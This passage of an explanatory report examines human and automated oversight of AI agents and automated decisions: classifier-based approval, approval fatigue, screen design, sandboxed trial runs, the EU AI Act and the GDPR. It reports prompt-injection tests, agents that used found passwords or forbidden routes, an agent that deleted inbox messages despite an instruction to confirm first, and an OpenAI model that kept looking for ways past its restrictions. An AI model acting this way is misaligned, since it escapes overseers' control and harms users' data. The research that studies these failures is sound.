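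The slower judgement also misses more dangerous actions, nine of the 52 real cases compared with three or four for the filter alone. If, for illustration, 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full process would stop about 17 of them and make 40 false alarms, so roughly 30% of its blocks would be right. The filter alone would stop two more but make about 800 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a dangerous action did nearly 400 times as much harm as a needless block. That seems unlikely for most programming, but it is easy to believe when a needless block wastes a few seconds and the dangerous action would wipe a live database.

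With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

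The company called 17% a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks. It said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. Whether to make it the default therefore depended on how carefully ordinary users approve actions.

### A dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

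The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed, so the two checks weren't independent. An organisation that kept the prompts and added the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. A person who clicks through prompts in this way adds almost nothing as a second safeguard and is still interrupted.

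People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Comparing each tester's early and late answers would settle the question, but it would require at least two dangerous commands per person.

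Anthropic designed this test of its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a disastrous command wouldn't have harmed them. People probably take more care with their own work, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier. I expect the classifier would still do better in a fairer test, at least against users who approve commands quickly.

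The swapped command was also easy for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request, because a command inserted at random has nothing to do with the task. Real mistakes often look like a sensible next step, and the classifier missed 17% of those in March, compared with 11% of the swapped commands in this test. The test also gives no false alarm rate for either side, so a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. It used only the ordinary prompt, although researchers have tried approval screens that give people more information.

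### Flagged sessions and hired attackers

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

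This comparison is weakened by the fact that users choose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level accidents simply because more of those sessions touch production.

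Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier works. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to review the blocks to know how many were right. The one engineer who comments on the blocks he received says they made sense.

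Outside testers provide better evidence on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but let through about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

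Another firm, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, or about two attempts in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Nearly all the protection in this test came from model refusal, so it says little about the classifier. The same firm's results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, say more about a checkpoint. An automatic reviewer there cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%, which means that it stopped about seven in ten of those that would have got through. (Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time the results came out.)

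### Harm that the command doesn't show

The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. For instance, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's files list under "clean". These usually delete temporary files, but they could delete the source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues at Singapore Management University built 102 tasks for *Shall We Approve?* (2026) in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The researchers ran auto mode with Anthropic's rules, but they used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the results don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it.

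Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the danger was more often visible, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. These modest differences are uncertain because the runs without approval used a different program to operate the agent.

Making the classifier stricter wouldn't help much. One text-only approver that read the whole conversation cut the harm in the 102 tasks to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It couldn't tell the harmful tasks from their twins because the text it could read was the same for both, and unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, it had no other information.

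Wu and colleagues propose running each command in a sealed copy of the project and giving the approver a short report of what it did. The system then either keeps the result or restores the copy. With this method inside Claude Code, and the same agent and approver model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-danger tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set. The method blocked 2% of the safe twins. It works only for effects that stay inside the copy, which excludes actions such as sending an email, and a malicious program might detect the copy and delay its harmful actions. The researchers also wrote the hidden-danger tasks themselves, partly to show this weakness. Anthropic has made a similar but smaller change by giving its classifier a list of what could be lost before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

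A series of acceptable steps can also add up to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company was using internally. The model sometimes kept looking for ways past its restrictions where earlier models had stopped, and the company's usual tests hadn't revealed this. OpenAI halted all internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and missed only minor ones, but it gives no counts. The halt was relatively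 easy because the model was still in limited internal use and no customers depended on it.

### What remains for the user to approve

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Some customers apply similar rules. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to Vorwerck.

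The manager's arrangement is safer than the engineer's because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering to switch modes. Switching to manual approval helps only if the user reads the commands. Even early in their sessions, the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

Auto mode began as a preview for one business plan in March. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except where people had chosen another setting. By 12 November, when Soldani last checked the documentation, it was the default on every plan. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including those in organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law or where an administrator has turned auto mode off. In late October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

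Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Keen users may have adopted it first, which could explain some of the difference in pull requests.

Soldani warns that auto mode is "not a sandbox and not a guarantee". A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and websites a command can reach, so it still limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

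The plan is now the main thing many users approve. One button under a plan accepts it and switches the session to auto mode, so a single click can authorise hours of work. Users seem to read plans, given how many they reject. But a plan might say "remove the old test data" without naming the folder, and a user who approves it has to rely on the classifier to detect if the agent picks the wrong one.

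## Experiments on what an approver of AI actions should see

A user who approves a harmful command may not have read it, or may have read it and found nothing wrong. A better screen can help only in the second case. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found both among 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking.)

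Problems with the user's review were among the causes in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Six reports involved both. In one example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense line of shell script that includes an error check and a search, and the user has to work out that it will change one word. Short commands such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as hard to understand.

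These counts can't show how often review fails, because people don't file reports when a prompt works. The researchers also had an AI agent do much of the labelling, though they checked its output. They attribute 218 of the reports partly to the safeguards in the reported agent's software and 168 partly to the model, so better prompts wouldn't remove many of the causes.

### The same facts in a different order

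Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people refuse more harmful requests when the screen shows them more information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A malicious instruction in a vendor's note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw rows that the agent copied several steps earlier.

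Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The third screen listed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts, but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect in a sentence or two, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and sending it would give them to the auditor. It left out whether the action broke the user's instructions.

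| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The action, the instructions and a log by time | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

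Giving people the facts produced most of the improvement. When the facts were rearranged, the rate of harmful approvals was another 8 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 points lower to 4 points higher, so rearranging them may have made no difference. Reliably detecting a true gap of 8 points would take roughly 450 harmful requests per screen, nearly four times as many as the study had, even if every decision were independent. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each arrangement.

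Real users meet far fewer malicious requests than the study's participants did. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, the consequence screen would stop about 31 more of the harmful requests than the short description. It would also stop about 580 more harmless requests and, at the median times, add 47 hours of reading. Ignoring the reading time, the consequence screen is worthwhile if a harmful action does at least 19 times as much damage as a needless refusal. People might also pay less attention when nearly every request is harmless, and twelve decisions are too few to show this.

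The volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequences. In practice, software has to work out the consequences by tracking which files the agent built from which. The researchers tested such a monitor separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. They then let it block requests without human involvement. Blocking reduced the number of malicious runs in which two small AI models carried out forbidden actions from 110 to 13 out of 240. Completed harmless runs fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. However, the monitor had a full record of what the agent did, and it missed many more violations when the record was incomplete.

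### Rules that postpone the decision

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other arrangements. Each of the 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the tasks required, for instance by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

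One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 did so only when a model had flagged the action. The remaining 35 first set four standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. People who had written them stopped 40% of the oversteps, compared with 60% in the group that saw every action and 54% in the group with the model. The adjusted gap between the rules group and the group that saw every action was 20 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rules group and the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

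Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, a soft block that postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer. Of the 245 oversteps (seven per person), "never" rules stopped 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the user. Users approved 133 of those, so they had personally approved most of the 148 oversteps that went ahead.

People who wrote rules also approved 67% of the oversteps they saw, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the rule writers weren't shown actions they had already allowed or forbidden. That difference doesn't explain their weaker protection overall, which was measured across all 245 oversteps. They may have assumed that any action reaching them was probably acceptable, but they weren't asked why they approved.

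All 31 rule writers who received the request let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but approving it was reasonable because it does little harm. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

The simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk, which may have made people more relaxed. Yan also recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment. The gap was 25 points when only the 16 randomly assigned rule writers were counted, so the late recruits don't account for the result.

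In the group with the model, the model flagged all seven oversteps, but people still approved 46% of them, so the combined catch rate was only 54%. If the flags had blocked actions outright, they would have stopped every overstep, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

### Running the command first

Yan's participants could read in plain words what each action would do. A command often doesn't reveal that, so Wu and colleagues proposed a trial run in a sealed copy. With their automated approver, Caper, harm remained in 7.8% of their tasks with hidden dangers and 6.7% of the broader set. The lowest rates among the six existing systems they compared it with were 35.3% and 14.8%.

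The researchers also varied what the approver received in addition to the conversation between user and agent, with these results on the hidden dangers:

| Extra evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Effects observed in the copy | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction made the approver very good at stopping harm, but it still blocked most of the harmless counterparts. Observation lets it tell harmful actions from harmless ones. In one task, the user asks for a database update, but the project's `make migrate` command also deletes three tables. The report from the copy shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper blocks the command, and the agent then backs up the database and runs only the update. The report is usually about one kilobyte long, so the approver doesn't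 have to read everything the command did.

Evidence doesn't make up for an approver's poor judgement. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it the observed effects cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model apparently became more willing to approve everything, including some dangerous commands. On the broader set, agents using Caper finished 48.6% of tasks without harm, compared with 57.4% when nobody checked them, and they stopped or declined more often. Each system attempted each task only once.

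Zhong and colleagues proposed YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them at the end. It also shows the agent what each command did so that the agent can undo mistakes. The user answers fewer prompts and reviews actual changes instead of commands. In the researchers' own test, agents undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

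YoloFS did less well in Wu and colleagues' comparison, where it left harm in 35.3% of the tasks with hidden dangers. Agents undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, and nearly all the runs in which they undid nothing ended in harm. The comparison appears to leave out the user's final review, which is half of Zhong and colleagues' design. But that review can't retrieve a password the agent has already sent to a stranger, so YoloFS is also meant to ask the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

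### A rule on paper and a gate

Programmers often write rules for a coding agent in a text file that the agent reads when it starts work. These rules work only if the agent refuses to break them, whereas a gate blocks a forbidden request whatever the agent has decided.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, named after the text format of most such files, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare the two. Three agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running on a DeepSeek model), worked on small programming jobs that tempted them to break a rule. In one job, the approved way of reaching an online service failed, but a route marked "do not use" would have completed the job. In another, the agent's password had stopped working, but a nearby file contained a more powerful one. A third included a planted instruction to send the agent's password to an outside address.

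The agents had no rules file, a file that included a rule against the forbidden step, or a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rule. Dhuri switched off the agents' usual permission prompts in all three conditions. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock service, with a fixed list of forbidden requests and no AI model.

| Condition | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request | What happened to the requests |
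|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 of 45 | The gate blocked them all |
| Rules file | On | 2 of 45 | The gate blocked them all |
| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 | They reached the service, which itself refused them in three runs |

Dhuri planned to run the first two conditions with and without the gate, but an error in the script left the gate on throughout. The experiment therefore can't show how often a rules file alone would have prevented a forbidden request from succeeding. The difference between three attempts and two is also far too small to show whether the file affected how often agents attempted such requests.

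The file may have had some effect, though five runs of one agent are weak evidence at most. In all five runs of one task without the file, OpenCode used a password it had found. With the file, no attempt to use the password succeeded, though the gate had to block one.

The file also affected ordinary work unpredictably, whereas a gate returns the same result for every agent. One rule required a safeguard against processing the same request twice. Codex added one to parts of the program where the task didn't require it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Three other agents (these tests also included Gemini CLI) interpreted the rule more loosely, and their scores barely changed.

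Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports that provide a larger body of evidence against relying on written instructions. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session, so even a perfectly obedient model would have failed. Yan recounts a similar case: a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox.

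The gate worked because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. It wouldn't have worked for an ambiguous instruction such as "clean up old branches".

### Five requests or five hundred

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) compares two imaginary programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. One escalates five actions a day and the other 500. Turan argues that the second can be less safe because of approval fatigue.

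This comes from a model, and no person took part in a trial. Turan assumes that a reviewer is completely reliable for the first *C* requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. For the request in position *n*, the reviewer's reliability is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every harmful request up to the 25th, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th position and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. A harmful request at a random position among 500 would have about a 27% chance of being caught. If the program selects five requests to show, the reviewer catches anything harmful among them, so the shorter list is safer only if it includes the harmful request more than about 27% of the time.

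Turan also ran the model on 125 sample actions that an AI model had scored for risk. With *C* at 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating too many actions can also help an attacker who buries one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. This attack succeeded 40% of the time when the program escalated 88% of harmless actions, and never when it escalated 26%.

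The model assumes fatigue, so its finding that too many requests do harm is unsurprising. The effect sizes depend on numbers that Turan chose and on a sample in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect also looks much too generous, since people in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If rested reviewers miss most dangerous commands, shorter lists will help much less.

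### Hidden harm and harm in plain sight

Better evidence helps approvers catch harm that the request conceals. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer harmful requests once they could see what had led up to them, and Caper's approver, a program, could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones once it had observed them running. The evidence is stronger for the program than for people, at least on whether the arrangement of facts matters, because the human study doesn't rule out that arrangement makes no difference.

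In Yan's study, by contrast, the prompt stated that the assistant was asking to read participants' private messages, and 17 of the 23 rule writers who saw it said yes. A clearer account of the consequences would have added little. A hard block or a "never" rule would have stopped the assistant. A "never" rule for private information would not have interfered with these users' tasks that day, because none required it.

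The researchers disagree about what to leave to people. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending a person only the cases that the monitor can't decide, with the missing evidence identified. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents wear down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and employers to train and rotate reviewers. Their position paper doesn't test these remedies. Yan's results are a reason for caution about both proposals, because people approved nearly half of the oversteps even when a model had flagged them. But those participants weren't trained reviewers, and the prompt didn't include the reason an action was flagged.

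In Yan's study, the rule writers answered about 11 prompts each and approved more oversteps than the people who answered 18, so the study also doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. This is consistent with Turan's model, in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would not yet be tired after 18 requests, but it suggests that something other than fatigue explains the difference.

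An experiment that tests fatigue and screen design together would need long sessions in which planted harmful requests are rare. If one request in 100 were harmful, testing each design on 450 harmful requests would require 45,000 decisions per design. At Hossain and colleagues' median of 33 seconds per decision, 100 people per design could make them in a little over four hours each.

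## The European Union's legal duty to make AI systems stoppable

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires a way to override and halt every AI system that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can put a system in this class, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. AI in products covered by the existing laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, can also be high-risk.

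These rules wouldn't cover many of the systems in earlier sections. Neither list includes share-trading algorithms or general coding agents. Robotaxis fall outside them because vehicles are among the products to which the Act's oversight rules don't directly apply. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple hard block on a drug order wouldn't count as AI.

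### Who must do what

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, reproduced as amended to July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out the provider's part. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

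The deployer's duties are in Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Builds in oversight measures, or specifies measures for the deployer to take | Appoints overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
| One bad output | Makes it possible to set the output aside | Follows the provider's instructions for use |
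| A fault in the system | Supplies a way to halt it safely | Suspends use and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| Records | Designs the system to keep logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |

Deployers must suspend a system once they have reason to think that using it, even according to the instructions, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights to an unacceptable degree. Deployers that never check their overseers' work are unlikely to find such a reason. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law.

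The overseer's five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may argue that a particular system doesn't need a stop button. Neither article specifies what happens to an output if nobody answers, limits how many cases an overseer handles, or requires anyone to measure how many bad outputs the overseer catches. The articles also don't personally oblige the overseer to step in.

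### Sixteen months late

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

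Articles 14 and 26 kept their wording, but two other changes could weaken them. The Commission may limit the oversight requirements for some products where existing product law gives equal protection. The Act's general duty to ensure that staff understand AI has become a duty to "take measures to support" their understanding, though deployers must still appoint trained overseers for high-risk systems.

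Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that a company sells in November 2027 and never redesigns could stay in use for years without a way to override it. If the tool is meant for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign.

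### When a score is already the decision

People in the EU have had a different protection since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

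Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organisation could seemingly avoid it by having a clerk sign each one. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score, but the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made decisions.

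The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled differently, neither party would have had to account for the score, because SCHUFA could have said that it had only prepared the decision, and the lender couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

A bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by giving an overseer a working override, but the score could still count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the overseer hardly ever uses it. The ruling is less clear about cases where the clerk and the program are in the same organisation. Palmiotto argues in *When is a decision automated?* (2024) that the legal definitions fit poorly with public authorities' migration and asylum systems, which often assist officials instead of replacing them.

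The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so this case was easy to decide. In harder cases, agreement alone is poor evidence that people draw strongly on a system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an external audit of VioGén in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). VioGén assesses the risk of domestic violence, and the audit found that police officers in Spain followed it in 95% of cases. Officers who judged every case afresh might also agree with a good system that often.

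Comparing people on either side of a cutoff would give a better answer. Suppose a bank's guideline is a score of 600, and it lends to 90% of applicants with 600 or 601 but 8% of those with 598 or 599. These applicants are nearly alike except for which side of the cutoff they are on. The side of the cutoff therefore determined the outcome of about 82 of every 100 of their applications, regardless of who signed the decision letter.

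*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The EDPS paper suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as if it were deciding alone.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying a person by matching them against a database, typically by their face and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

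The requirement for a second person also has a large exemption. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The need for speed is a reasonable ground for the exemption when police scan a crowd with a live camera, because the person may be gone before a second officer checks the match. But it is a weak ground when they search stored footage a week later. When police search stored footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, the Act also requires them to seek permission from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from objective facts. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match.

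### What nurses' double checks achieve

For decades, hospitals have required two people to check certain drugs, so their experience is a useful test of the two-person rule. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies of double checking, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

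An earlier review, *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), includes a more encouraging randomised trial, in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked instead of one.

The largest problem may be how nurses carry out the check. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these. The observers counted a check as independent if the second nurse worked out the answer alone, and as "primed" if the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

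| Where policy required a double check | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) |

The nurses nearly always did a double check, but almost never an independent one. Where the policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with one as without (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the checks may have helped somewhat or not at all. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well those work.

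Where the check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses who wanted a second opinion may have paid more attention, or the situations in which they asked for one may have differed in other ways.

Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If checks prevented errors at the same rate as in the older trial, preventing one error would take about 125 hours of checking. This is only a rough guide because the two hospitals differed and counted errors differently, but a hospital could use some of those hours for other safety measures.

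The word "separately" in Article 14 is the most important part of the two-person rule and the hardest to enforce. Two signatures on a form look the same whether the second person studied the photographs or heard a colleague say "it's him". The EDPS describes a parallel double check, in which neither person knows the other's decision. Software could enforce this by hiding the first answer until the second person has answered.

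### Officers and facial recognition alerts

Even an independent second check will let through some false matches, because two people who look alike to one officer may well look alike to another. The best-known account of how officers judge alerts in the street is Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They observed six of the force's trial deployments and analysed 42 matches.

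Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 matches as not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four of the people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed the match was right for eight and wrong for 14. Fussey and Murray describe a presumption in favour of intervening.

Nobody checked whether the 16 dismissed matches were wrong. If all of them were, the officers caught 16 of 30 known false matches, or 53%. A second officer with the same catch rate, judging entirely independently, would have cut the 14 wrongful stops to six or seven. More would probably have remained in practice, because those 14 were the cases where the two faces looked most alike. The second officer might also have dismissed some of the eight correct matches.

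Facial recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so officers now see a smaller share of false matches. But approval fatigue may make the remaining false matches harder to catch.

Choosing a better checker could help more than adding a second one. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a person among the candidates that such software had picked from a database of passport photographs. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, but specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. A deployer that appoints two experienced but untested officers could therefore meet the two-person rule and still have checkers who are wrong about half the time.

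### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made an influential argument that laws like Article 14 rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

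Green argues that all three approaches require something people mostly can't do. People defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. A policy that relies on people to catch errors therefore doesn't provide the protection it is meant to.

He also argues that the promise of oversight is itself harmful, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty or unjust system on the grounds that a person will correct it. When the system does harm, the clerk who failed to intervene takes the blame instead of the people who chose and built it. On this view, a useless check is worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the system itself.

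Much of the evidence in the EDPS paper supports him. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Poland's job centres, some local managers discouraged or forbade clerks from overriding the software. The paper also describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments while its makers relied on doctors to notice.

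Other evidence counts against the strong version of the claim. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline often investigated high-risk families even when the displayed scores were too low. They had time, their own information and the authority to disagree. Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a person to be present but don't ensure those conditions.

Under his proposal, an agency would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. Article 14 does not require evidence that the overseers are effective.

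### What officials say in reply

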